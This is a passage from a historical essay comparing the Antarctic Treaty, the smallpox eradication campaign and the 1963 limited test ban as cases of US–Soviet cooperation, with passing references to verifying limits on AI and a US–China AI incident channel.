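Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, but it lets governments use soldiers and military equipment to support science. The United States insisted on this exception because its navy supplied the American stations. The Soviet Union resisted it for a long time.

Article IV leaves the territorial claims unresolved. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken anyone's claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A government therefore gains no territory by building another station, and it can still tell its public that its claim is as good as ever. The two superpowers kept whatever rights they thought they had.

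The ban on nuclear explosions and radioactive waste, in Article V, came late in the negotiations. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for the conference in October 1959, did not list it among the provisions Washington required. In early November Australia and Argentina proposed allowing non-military explosions after notice and consultation. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, Phleger reported to Dulles's successor, Christian Herter, that Argentina, Chile and New Zealand would have preferred a complete ban. The Soviet delegates also preferred one, arguing that exceptions would undermine Article I and complicate inspection, but they were willing to sign a treaty that did not mention the subject.

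Article VII gives each of the twelve governments, and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica, the right to appoint its own citizens as observers. The United Nations text of the treaty gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas." This includes stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft at the points where they load and unload. Observers may also inspect from the air. A government must tell the others its observers' names, but it does not need permission to send them. Because no international agency decides whom to inspect, the negotiators avoided the argument about vetoes that had taken up so much of 1946.

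The treaty also contains no penalties. Quarles had urged the National Security Council not to seek any unenforceable agreement with Moscow, but the treaty only calls on governments to consult each other and settle disputes peacefully. Hayton records that the United States and Britain wanted the International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction, but the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused.

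### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

The Soviet government was then refusing to let foreign inspectors travel freely on its own soil, a dispute that dominated the talks on nuclear testing. A year and a half before the conference, American intelligence agencies had set out most of the reasons for its different attitude to Antarctica in the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). They had no evidence of Soviet military interest there beyond the possible uses of scientific data, and they thought missile tests, submarine bases and airfields were all unlikely. They believed Moscow wanted free access for its scientists and a status equal to any other country's.

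The treaty opened the American stations and their naval crews to Soviet observers, which presumably made it easier for the Soviet government to accept the exception allowing military personnel to support research. In return, the Soviet government opened a few research stations, where inspectors would find instruments and fuel but no targets for American bombers.

The calculation used for the atomic energy talks roughly illustrates the difference. In those talks, a government with 20 to gain and 80 to lose had to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would cooperate. If the Antarctic agreement offered a gain of only 5 but risked a loss of 1, a government had to be only about 17 percent sure, which was possible even for deeply suspicious governments. No one had to disarm first either, because neither side had weapons in Antarctica.

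The one larger risk for Moscow was that accepting inspection in Antarctica could have weakened its case against inspectors on Soviet territory, since some Western commentators hoped the arrangement would be a model for worldwide disarmament. The evidence about how Soviet leaders weighed this risk comes mostly from American documents, and a record of the leaders' own discussions might change this account.

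### How much the thaw of 1959 explains

| Date | Antarctica | US–Soviet relations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2, 1958 | The United States invites eleven governments to talks. | The Berlin crisis has not yet begun. |
| November 1958 | American diplomats present draft articles on the 11th. | On the 27th Khrushchev gives the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. |
| April 28–May 14, 1959 | Soviet and American diplomats settle most of their differences. | The Berlin deadline of May 27 is near. Foreign ministers meet in Geneva from May 11 to discuss it. |
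| September 1959 | The twelve governments prepare for the conference. | Khrushchev visits the United States. |
| October 15–December 1, 1959 | The conference meets, and all twelve governments sign. | The thaw continues. |
| May–August 1960 | The Senate holds hearings in June and consents on August 10. The United States ratifies on August 18. | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 on May 1, and the Paris summit collapses two weeks later. |
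| November 2, 1960 | The Soviet Union ratifies. | Relations remain hostile. |
| June 23, 1961 | The treaty enters into force. | Khrushchev renewed his Berlin demands in Vienna earlier in June. The Berlin Wall goes up in August. |

Vasily Kuznetsov, who led the Soviet delegation, credited the conference's success to "favourable conditions." Beck takes these to be the scientific cooperation of the Geophysical Year, progress in the Geneva talks on nuclear testing, and Khrushchev's visit. He adds that the governments were perhaps fortunate to sign five months before the U-2 incident. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, written as the conference opened, remarked on how thoroughly the American and Soviet delegates agreed.

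Much of that agreement dated from five months earlier. On May 11, 1959, the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch and went through the draft treaty with him. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* is Daniels's own account. The two men found no basic disagreement about peaceful use. Menshikov foresaw no major difficulty over inspection, and diplomats from the two countries had agreed two weeks earlier that they could drop any limit on the number of observers. He also seemed willing to look for a formula on claims. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the governments still disagreed only about which other countries could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

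The Soviet Union had accepted the main terms, including inspection, four months before Khrushchev's visit and while his ultimatum over Berlin still stood, so the visit cannot have caused the acceptance. A smaller easing of tensions may have helped. Daniels first noticed the Soviet diplomats "thawing out" in late April, after Moscow and the Western powers had arranged to talk about Berlin. The CIA's estimate had also predicted that Moscow would decide about an Antarctic treaty with its other East–West negotiations in mind. Relations in the spring of 1959 fell short of détente, but they were stable in the most modest sense, in which governments are out of acute crisis and have working channels of communication.

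The thaw that autumn probably did help settle the two remaining issues. The United States gave up on compulsory jurisdiction. The Soviet Union, which had tried to get more countries into the conference, accepted a rule that members of the United Nations could join freely but any other country needed the consent of all the governing parties. This allowed Washington to keep out East Germany and Communist China. Without the thaw, either issue could have dragged on into 1960, and a signing ceremony would have been much harder to hold after the Paris summit collapsed.

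The treaty still needed Senate approval in the summer of 1960, when the two superpowers were barely on speaking terms. A New Zealand newspaper editorial of June 21, Papers Past's *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), asked whether this small gain would be "jettisoned with all the summit hopes." American critics argued that the exception for military personnel, which the United States had demanded, would help the Soviets evade the ban. Senator Clair Engle called the treaty a triumph for the Soviet Union, as Myhre recounts in *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings*. Both superpowers ratified it anyway. Confirming a finished agreement is easier than making one, and rejecting this one would have reopened the quarrel over claims. Still, both governments chose to bind themselves when relations were bad, so the thaw better explains when the treaty was signed than why they accepted it.

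### A contest that had hardly begun

The treaty is a weaker counterexample because American officials do not seem to have regarded the danger it dealt with as a threat to all humanity. Its preamble refers to the interests of mankind, but in private they talked about territory, prestige, Australian fears and possible Soviet bases. Nobody at the National Security Council meeting spoke of a threat to human survival. Their silence is good evidence because the records are unusually frank. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014) suggests that officials may have spoken more openly because the issue was not urgent. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, denied that the negotiators were altruistic. In his view, they gained little from the treaty, but each stood to lose something without it, and the "fear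 of chaos" over claims was a main reason for signing.

The case therefore cannot refute the strict claim, which concerns threats to all humanity. It does count against the broader idea behind that claim, that governments which fear each other will turn any new issue into a competition. The Joint Chiefs proposed such a competition, but Dulles rejected it on national security grounds because he thought restraint would serve the United States better. In Sears's theory, the national account of a danger leads governments to try to get ahead of their rivals, but here it led to a ban.

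The Antarctic Treaty was possible because the race to build military bases there had barely started. Suppose a base is worth 2 to the country that builds it and −10 to its rival. If both build, each ends up at −8, and if neither does, each stays at 0. A country that builds alone gains 2, but if inspectors can discover its base early, the rival can respond and both fall to −8. Both are therefore better off with a ban and inspections. If one country already has a base and the other needs years to build one, a ban would take the owner from 2 to 0, so it will refuse or ask for something in return. The United States was in this position in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb.

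Agreement is also easier before a contest starts, because neither government knows which of them would win. The Collingridge dilemma still applies, since governments seldom negotiate about a danger that nobody has seen yet, but the end of the Geophysical Year and the shooting on the Antarctic Peninsula gave them a reason to negotiate. Without these events, Washington and Moscow could just as easily have ignored the continent because of its low military value.

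Gray's followers could cite the treaty as a perfect example of his paradox, since it was an arms control agreement that was possible because nobody much wanted the arms. The best reply is that the agreement was not easy to reach. It was the first arms control treaty of the postwar period, and it took eighteen months of talks and a president willing to overrule his military chiefs. *The Guardian* reported in December 1959 that the Soviet Union had not joined Western governments in such an agreement since the Cold War began. History Today's *Securing Antarctica by Treaty* notes that all three nuclear-armed states of the time agreed to keep the whole continent free of nuclear weapons.

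Governments also used the treaty's inspection powers. In January 1964 American observers visited the stations of six countries, including the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the inspections. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty when they fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The treaty has no end date, though many people, including a few of the diplomats who had negotiated it, believed it would expire in 1991. That year its members added a protocol on protecting the environment.

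This record is good evidence that an agreement between enemies can outlast the mood in which they signed it. It is weaker evidence about agreements on weapons that a government badly wants, because no member has had a strong reason to put a military base or a missile in Antarctica. The recent trouble has instead concerned American participation. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the United States had largely withdrawn from shaping the continent's future over the previous year, and that it sent what was probably a smaller delegation than usual, under relatively new leaders, to the members' 2025 meeting in Milan.

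## The eradication of smallpox, 1958–1980

In May 1958, the same month the United States invited the Soviet Union to talks on Antarctica, a Soviet health official went to Minneapolis and proposed that the world eradicate smallpox. The most common form killed about a third of those who caught it. Smallpox may have killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as died in all the century's wars. The last natural case occurred in October 1977, after a campaign that relied heavily on Soviet vaccine and American money.

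The historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) draws on American archives, the archives of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, and two accounts by insiders. One is *Smallpox eradication* (1998), an article in which Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran the campaign, called it "a cold war victory." The other is the official history, WHO (1988), which Henderson wrote with four colleagues, including the Soviet health official Ivan Ladnyi. The two accounts are therefore not independent, and Henderson and his colleagues had little reason to dwell on quarrels.

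### A Soviet proposal and an American malaria program

The Soviet Union walked out of the WHO in 1948 and returned under Nikita Khrushchev, whose policy of "peaceful coexistence" meant competing with the West without going to war. Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy minister of health, presented the smallpox proposal to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member governments. For his American hosts, he began with an 1806 letter from Thomas Jefferson telling Edward Jenner, the discoverer of the vaccine, that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

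Zhdanov's argument was mostly about money. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travelers kept bringing it back from Afghanistan and Iran. Manela puts these imported cases at hundreds a year. The official history's chapter *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* reports only 537 from 1950 to 1957, or about 67 a year. Even countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating everyone in case it returned, but all countries could stop if the disease were eliminated everywhere. Zhdanov thought eradication would take ten years at most, and he offered 25 million doses of a freeze-dried vaccine that could withstand tropical heat.

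The assembly approved the goal unanimously in 1959, but the American delegation showed no enthusiasm. Since 1955 the WHO had been running a campaign to eradicate malaria, which the United States largely paid for and in which the Soviet Union had no role. Manela sees the smallpox proposal as a Soviet attempt to seize the initiative in international health. For the American response, he cites a briefing paper for Khrushchev's visit in September 1959, which advised officials to praise the malaria program and invite Moscow to support it.

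The United States had doubted the plan before the Soviet Union adopted it, so rivalry does not fully explain this coolness. In 1953 Brock Chisholm, the Canadian who was the WHO's first director-general, proposed eradicating smallpox, which would have cost the organization about $131,000 a year. The Soviet Union was absent, yet delegates from the United States, Britain and seven other countries objected, and the assembly dropped the idea in 1955.

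### Seven years without money

The WHO estimated in 1959 that vaccinating everyone in the infected countries would cost about $98 million, most of which those countries would have to pay themselves. Manela, following Henderson, puts the program's own budget in these years at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The spending table in the official history gives lower figures for the early years, with $64,097 in 1959 and $76,118 in 1961, and spending passes $200,000 only in 1966. WHO headquarters had one doctor and a secretary working on smallpox, and 28 professionals working on malaria.

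Soviet delegates complained about this almost every year. In 1965 one of them said the WHO treated malaria eradication as its "favourite daughter" and smallpox eradication as a foster child. But by then the United States was no longer the main obstacle. An American delegate had argued in 1963 for funding smallpox eradication from the WHO's regular budget, and in 1964 the two superpowers and four other countries sponsored a resolution asking for a definite plan.

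Much of the resistance now came from Marcolino Candau, a Brazilian malaria specialist who had succeeded Chisholm. His staff believed that eradication required vaccinating at least 80 percent of the population everywhere, and he knew from his own work that nobody could do this in the Amazon. The malaria campaign was already failing, and he feared that a second failure would ruin the WHO's reputation. The superpowers' rivalry can therefore explain some of the delay, mainly in the first few years. Later, the malaria campaign and honest doubts about feasibility mattered more.

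Several countries made progress anyway. Smallpox was endemic in 59 countries and territories in 1959 and in only 31 by early 1967. China, which was then outside the WHO, eliminated the disease in about 1961.

### Why Washington changed its mind

The malaria campaign relied on the insecticide DDT, and mosquitoes were becoming resistant to it. Smallpox looked like an easier target. The virus lived only in humans, nearly everyone who caught it had visible symptoms, and a single vaccination gave long protection. By 1962 several American public health experts were recommending smallpox as the best candidate for worldwide eradication.

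A political opening came when the United Nations named 1965 International Cooperation Year and President Johnson wanted an initiative to announce. On May 18, 1965, he declared that the United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975."

Manela argues that the Vietnam War played a large part in this decision, because the war was hurting America's image in poorer countries and fighting smallpox was a cheap and uncontroversial way to repair it. This motive is plausible and the timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. The documents he quotes concern the Cooperation Year and do not mention the war. The official history also cites the Cooperation Year, along with an American measles program in West Africa that Henderson and his colleagues wanted to turn into a smallpox program.

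Manela has firmer evidence that officials defended health programs at home as a weapon against communism. Setting aside humanity and brotherhood, one administration official told his audience, "The best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty." He argued that healthy allies would be better able to resist it. The administration was thus telling some Americans that its health programs would help win the Cold War, while telling foreigners that the programs would transcend it. The speech is undated and covers foreign health aid in general, so it is better evidence of how officials justified such programs than of why Johnson chose smallpox.

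### A budget that neither superpower wanted

In May 1966 Candau asked the assembly for $2.4 million for smallpox, on top of the WHO's ordinary budget. Manela believes Candau expected the rich countries to refuse. France proposed a smaller total, with about $1 million for smallpox. The Soviet Union, which had demanded a serious program for eight years, supported this proposal. The United States proposed $1.4 million.

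The assembly rejected both proposals. Candau's budget needed 58 votes and received 60, the narrowest margin for any budget in the WHO's history. Most of its support came from developing countries, and delegates from western and central Africa, where the United States had promised to pay for a regional program, were especially keen.

According to the Science History Institute, the State Department had told its delegates to support money for smallpox without openly supporting eradication, because it did not want to appear to cooperate with Moscow. That instruction is hard to reconcile with Johnson's public pledge a year earlier. The official history gives a more mundane reason for American reluctance, that Washington thought the WHO's regular budget should pay for technical advice and voluntary gifts should provide supplies. In either case, neither superpower was willing to sacrifice much.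 The full $2.4 million would add about $800,000 to the American contribution for the year.

### Soviet vaccine, American money and an agency between them

Henderson moved to Geneva in late 1966 to run the campaign, on loan from the US Communicable Disease Center (now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC), which continued to pay his salary. Senior WHO officials had pressed for his appointment because they thought that if the United States wanted smallpox eradicated, it should lead the effort. The Soviets objected that a Russian should run a program that the Soviet Union had proposed.

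Henderson later recalled how he won over the Soviets. When he asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to continue the vaccine donations, Venediktov replied that Moscow had "checked you out" and would support him fully, though it could guarantee vaccine only one year at a time. But according to the official history that Henderson helped write, in May 1966, before Henderson took the job, Venediktov had publicly promised 25 million doses a year for three years. Both accounts could be accurate, but Soviet support probably depended less on trust in Henderson than his story suggests.

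He did handle the relationship carefully. He gave the Soviet Union public credit for starting the program, visited Moscow, and raised problems with its vaccine in private. In a confidential memorandum in October 1968, he told colleagues that such problems should "not be openly discussed." A 1958 WHO rule requiring donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality helped him. From 1967 his staff applied it to all vaccine in WHO-supported programs, so he could treat a weak Soviet batch as a technical fault and avoid a political dispute.

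Henderson also used the superpowers' influence. He briefed both delegations before each assembly and relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda so that he could shame governments making little progress. American and Soviet diplomats pressured uncooperative health officials in infected countries. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of specimens.

Henderson recalled only one real failure in the collaboration, Ladnyi's refusal to let the final report quote the Soviet dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela finds the relationship "more fraught and fragile" in the archives than in Henderson's account, although the disputes he describes were small. Manela attributes much of the success to neglect by the White House and the Kremlin, which gave the program little attention once they had approved it and left officials below them unusually free. The CDC's director,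 for example, moved staff and money into smallpox work in Bangladesh and was asked few questions about it.

The intensified campaign began in January 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. The WHO could not order any government to take part. It never had more than 150 professional staff on the program, while as many as 150,000 people worked in the field, according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history. Field workers began with mass vaccination and increasingly turned to finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. A new forked needle, which *Vaccination in the Intensified Programme* traces to an American company, made the vaccine go four times as far. Most people cooperated, but in South Asia some vaccinators used force against those who refused. An international commission certified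 the eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

The two governments made very different contributions:

| Contribution | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Money, goods and services, 1967–1979 | $25.0 million | $8.8 million |
| Part of this given through the WHO's smallpox account | $7.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Vaccine given directly to countries, 1958–1979 | about 190 million doses | about 1,400 million doses |
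| Vaccine given through the WHO's account, 1967–1984 | 2.4 million doses | about 298 million doses |

International spending on the campaign from 1967 to 1979 totaled about $98 million, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. Sweden gave $15.7 million, nearly twice the Soviet figure. But the Soviet figure is probably too low, because donors valued their vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses when it cost industrialized countries $30 to $40 to make. Manela writes that the Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used, but two billion is close to the number of doses that countries donated. The Soviet Union gave about 83 percent of those. Its share of all the vaccine used was smaller, since by 1971 the infected regions were producing about 250 million doses a year themselves.

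The table also shows that each superpower gave most of its aid directly to countries of its choice. The United States supplied its own vaccine to twenty countries in western and central Africa, while Soviet vaccine went mainly to Asian countries, including India, Afghanistan and Burma. Much of the collaboration was therefore parallel work that the WHO coordinated. The two efforts overlapped most clearly in India. By 1963, two years before Johnson's pledge, India's national campaign was receiving American funds and about 100 million Soviet doses a year.

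### How much détente explains

*Smallpox Eradication*, a joint project of two American policy institutes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Brookings Institution, studies the campaign as a model for cooperation between the United States and China. It describes the United States and the Soviet Union as rivals that wanted "practical applications of détente" and also wanted to show off their strengths. It uses "détente" loosely, dating it from Khrushchev's arrival in power. The détente of 1969–1979 came too late to explain the main decisions. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958, the United States committed itself in 1965, and the assembly voted the money in 1966.

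Most of the fieldwork took place during détente, so better relations may have brought more help, but the spending figures show little sign of this. International spending fell from $7.5 million in 1969 to $5.0 million in 1973, a period that includes the Moscow summit of 1972. Direct aid to infected countries, most of it American and Soviet, fell from $4.3 million to $1.0 million. The main reasons were that western and central Africa had eliminated the disease by 1970 and that India was making more of its own vaccine. But the campaign was chronically short of money, and neither superpower made up the shortfall. When spending rose to $13.3 million in 1975, much of the increase came from Sweden and other smaller donors.

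A more modest improvement in relations did matter. Zhdanov could make his proposal only because the Soviet Union had returned to the WHO as part of its opening to the West after Stalin's death. As with Antarctica, the two governments needed a place to talk but did not have to settle their wider disputes. They kept working together through the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. Nobody can tell whether the collaboration would have survived the collapse of détente, because the commission certified the eradication the same month Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

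### Competing for credit

The most important finding in this case is that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union slowed the smallpox program at first and later helped to drive it. Both governments wanted credit in the developing world. Initially they could compete by backing separate programs, and smallpox eradication suffered because the United States, the richer of the two, was backing malaria eradication. Once the malaria campaign faltered, Washington needed another success, and the most promising candidate was the smallpox program that Moscow had proposed. By joining it, the United States gained a share of the credit instead of leaving more of it to the Soviet Union.

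Chisholm's plan is a rough test of this argument. No superpower backed smallpox eradication in 1953, and the idea died within two years. After 1958 Soviet delegates raised it every year, and the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, credits them with keeping interest alive when the WHO was giving it almost no support. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1958 proposal also came with a large gift of vaccine, and by 1965 the failure of the malaria campaign had freed attention for another disease.

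Competition for prestige can just as easily produce two rival projects, as it did here until the mid-1960s. It then led to cooperation because the governments that both superpowers were courting wanted smallpox gone and did not much care who got the credit. The superpowers could also share the credit through the WHO, which Manela calls a "neutral receptacle" for recognition that neither would have conceded to the other. But competition for prestige did little to raise money. Each government wanted to be seen supporting eradication while trying to keep the budget down.

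American and Soviet scientists had already worked together on polio. The American virologist Albert Sabin had developed an oral vaccine but could not test it widely at home, because so many Americans had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. The Soviet Union had a growing polio problem and millions of unvaccinated children. Mikhail Chumakov, the head of Moscow's polio institute, visited Sabin in January 1956, and Sabin went to Moscow that June after the FBI had interrogated him twice. The State Department then let him send samples of his virus, although the Defense Department warned that the Soviets could turn them into weapons. The trials ran from 1958 to 1960, through Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin and the downing of the U-2, and gave the world a second effective polio vaccine. The Science History Institute reports that more than 90 million people in the Soviet Union had received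 it by the end of 1960.

### A grave danger that nobody treated as an emergency

Eradicating smallpox presented few of the difficulties that had defeated the atomic energy talks. American officials estimated at the time that routine smallpox vaccination cost the United States about $20 million a year, and later studies put the cost at nearly $150 million. Even on the lower estimate, eradication would save $200 million over ten years. If the United States expected to spend $25 million on the campaign, taking part made financial sense as long as the chance of success was above 12.5 percent. A government that wrongly trusted its rival in 1946 could have been left defenseless, whereas one that did so in the smallpox campaign would have lost some money, and the people it had helped to vaccinate would still have been immune.

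Progress was easy to check because health workers could look for patients with a distinctive rash. They worked mostly outside the United States and the Soviet Union, and learned nothing of military value about either country. The campaign did not require either government to give up anything it wanted, and the Soviet Union secretly continued to develop smallpox as a weapon throughout the campaign.

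Apart from prestige, neither side stood to gain much at the other's expense. Both had already eliminated the disease at home and worried mainly about imported cases. Johnson came close to describing a common threat when he said no country was safe while smallpox existed anywhere. But he did not call it a threat to human survival, and his government considered a WHO budget of $1.4 million a suitable response. In Vuori's terms, the two governments perceived a danger and acted against it without securitizing it.

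Like the Antarctic Treaty, the campaign therefore cannot refute the strict claim. It is stronger evidence than the treaty against the broader view that rivalry blocks agreement, because rivalry helped produce this agreement. It also complicates Sears's theory, since governments ended one of the deadliest diseases in history without a great-power consensus, using ordinary health budgets and with very little attention from their leaders.

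That lack of attention may even have protected the campaign. If either government had declared smallpox a matter of national survival, its military would have had more say and might have objected to cooperation, as the Defense Department did to sending Sabin's virus to Moscow. Mid-level doctors could run a program that cost each superpower a few million dollars a year, but only leaders could have agreed to give up a weapon or accept foreign inspectors on home soil. The smallpox campaign provides no evidence about whether fear of a common danger would persuade leaders to do so.

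## The test ban treaty of 1963

On August 5, 1963, about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Both superpowers wanted to test nuclear weapons, whereas neither had much use for a base in Antarctica. They had carried out more than 200 nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, and military leaders in both countries had pressed for them. The test ban is therefore better evidence of whether enemies can give up something they value than the Antarctic Treaty or the eradication of smallpox.

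### Fallout and the moratorium

In 1954 the American Bravo test in the Pacific produced a 15-megaton explosion, almost twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one crew member. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

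Campaigns against testing spread around the world, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a monitoring network. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year if Moscow did the same. All three nuclear states hurried to finish their tests that autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban.

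The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. It survived Khrushchev's first ultimatum over Berlin and the U-2 incident, though the incident ended hopes of a test ban agreement at the Paris summit. On September 1, 1961, less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet Union resumed testing. In October it set off a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful ever detonated. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organization CNA, classes the moratorium as a success that ended in failure.

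### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators could not agree on how to check a ban on underground tests. An underground explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does. The scientists at Geneva thought that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, roughly a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. New American data soon suggested that telling tests from earthquakes would be much harder than they had thought. The American analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. Other American scientists calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.

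The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet government claimed that each country's own instruments were enough. At times it accepted a few inspections anyway.

| Date | Annual inspections the West wanted | Annual inspections Moscow would accept |
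|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy had privately authorized 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | No figure, because the West set aside the underground ban | None |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, a secret test would have a 7 percent chance of a visit under the American proposal of seven inspections and a 3 percent chance under the Soviet proposal of three. A government that carried out five secret tests would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one visit under the American proposal and 14 percent under the Soviet one. Good intelligence would improve these odds, but inspectors might visit the right place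 and still find nothing.

Better instruments could do as much as extra inspections. If seismologists could rule out all but 30 of the 100 tremors, three inspections would cover 10 percent of the rest, whereas seven inspections would cover only 7 percent of all 100. By 1962 American research had found fewer tremors that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than expected. Washington lowered its demands, while Moscow argued that the same research made inspection unnecessary.

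In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, Daley (2026) points out that both figures, three inspections and seven, were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that no technical expert had produced either. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so a compromise on five would probably not have produced a treaty.

Khrushchev objected to the inspectors themselves. He told the British ambassador in March 1963 that the West wanted to send spies into the Soviet Union, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He had some reason to be suspicious. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and in late 1962 the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had given the West secrets about Soviet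 forces. The atomic energy talks of 1946 had run into the same difficulty.

A ban limited to the air, space and the sea avoided this problem because countries could detect most violations from outside Soviet territory. An explosion in the atmosphere sends out sound waves and an electromagnetic pulse, and the wind carries its debris across borders. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. The limited ban would also stop most fallout, the effect of testing that the public feared most, while allowing weapons laboratories to continue testing underground.

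The West proposed versions of this ban in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and Moscow rejected them all. According to the Hoover Institution, Soviet officials thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing, and saw that other countries could develop nuclear weapons that way. In November 1961 the Soviet Union offered to ban tests in the air, space and the sea if everyone also suspended underground tests, without inspection, while working out a system of control. The West refused. So both sides had proposed a ban in those three environments before the Cuban crisis, but they disagreed over whether underground testing should stop too.

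### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. After thirteen days in which both governments feared war, Khrushchev agreed to remove them. In December he wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year under a test ban. He said he had changed his mind because an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would accept two to four. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. When talks in New York in January failed, Khrushchev felt misled, and in March he said he would not add a single inspection to his offer.

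American officials were gloomy that spring. Members of Congress from both parties attacked the proposed treaty as too weak, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing in all environments. But Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept corresponding secretly with Khrushchev. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, also carried messages between Washington and Moscow. By early June the three leaders had agreed to high-level talks.

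Kennedy announced the talks on June 10 in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt." On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline," a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. On July 2, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and in the sea, and dropped his demand for a halt to underground tests.

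The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev in Moscow on July 15. They first asked for a complete ban, but Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of inspections and compared their promises not to spy to a cat promising not to eat the bacon. They agreed on the limited ban in principle that day. Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Harriman and Hailsham put this off by saying they had to consult their allies. The negotiators argued longer over a withdrawal clause. The Americans wanted the right to leave if China tested a bomb, but Gromyko refused to mention nuclear explosions, so they settled on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. The governments signed the treaty 21 days after the talks began, according to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats'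 oral histories.

Kennedy still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In return for their support, they demanded a vigorous program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring of other countries. Kennedy agreed, and on September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

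### Fear after Cuba

The usual explanation is that the missile crisis frightened both leaders into cooperating. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), the crisis shook them deeply and gave them the first impetus for serious nuclear arms control. Burr and Montford also think it increased both sides' interest in a test ban. On this account, cooperation did not require détente, because the danger gave enemies a reason to cooperate, and the crisis produced both the treaty and the thaw.

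Fear best explains the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and each leader had seen how easily a delay could lead to a mistake. A direct link reduced that danger with almost no sacrifice by either side. It required no inspectors and gave neither government an advantage. For the same reasons, it is a natural precedent for the AI incident channel with Beijing that Washington announced in 2026.

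The test ban fits this explanation less well. Negotiations had begun four years before the crisis, and in the spring of 1960 the two sides came close to a partial ban. Khrushchev's December letter may show the effect of fear, but he attributed his offer to what Dean had supposedly said. The West had also offered a limited ban two months before the crisis, and Khrushchev did not accept one until eight months after the crisis.

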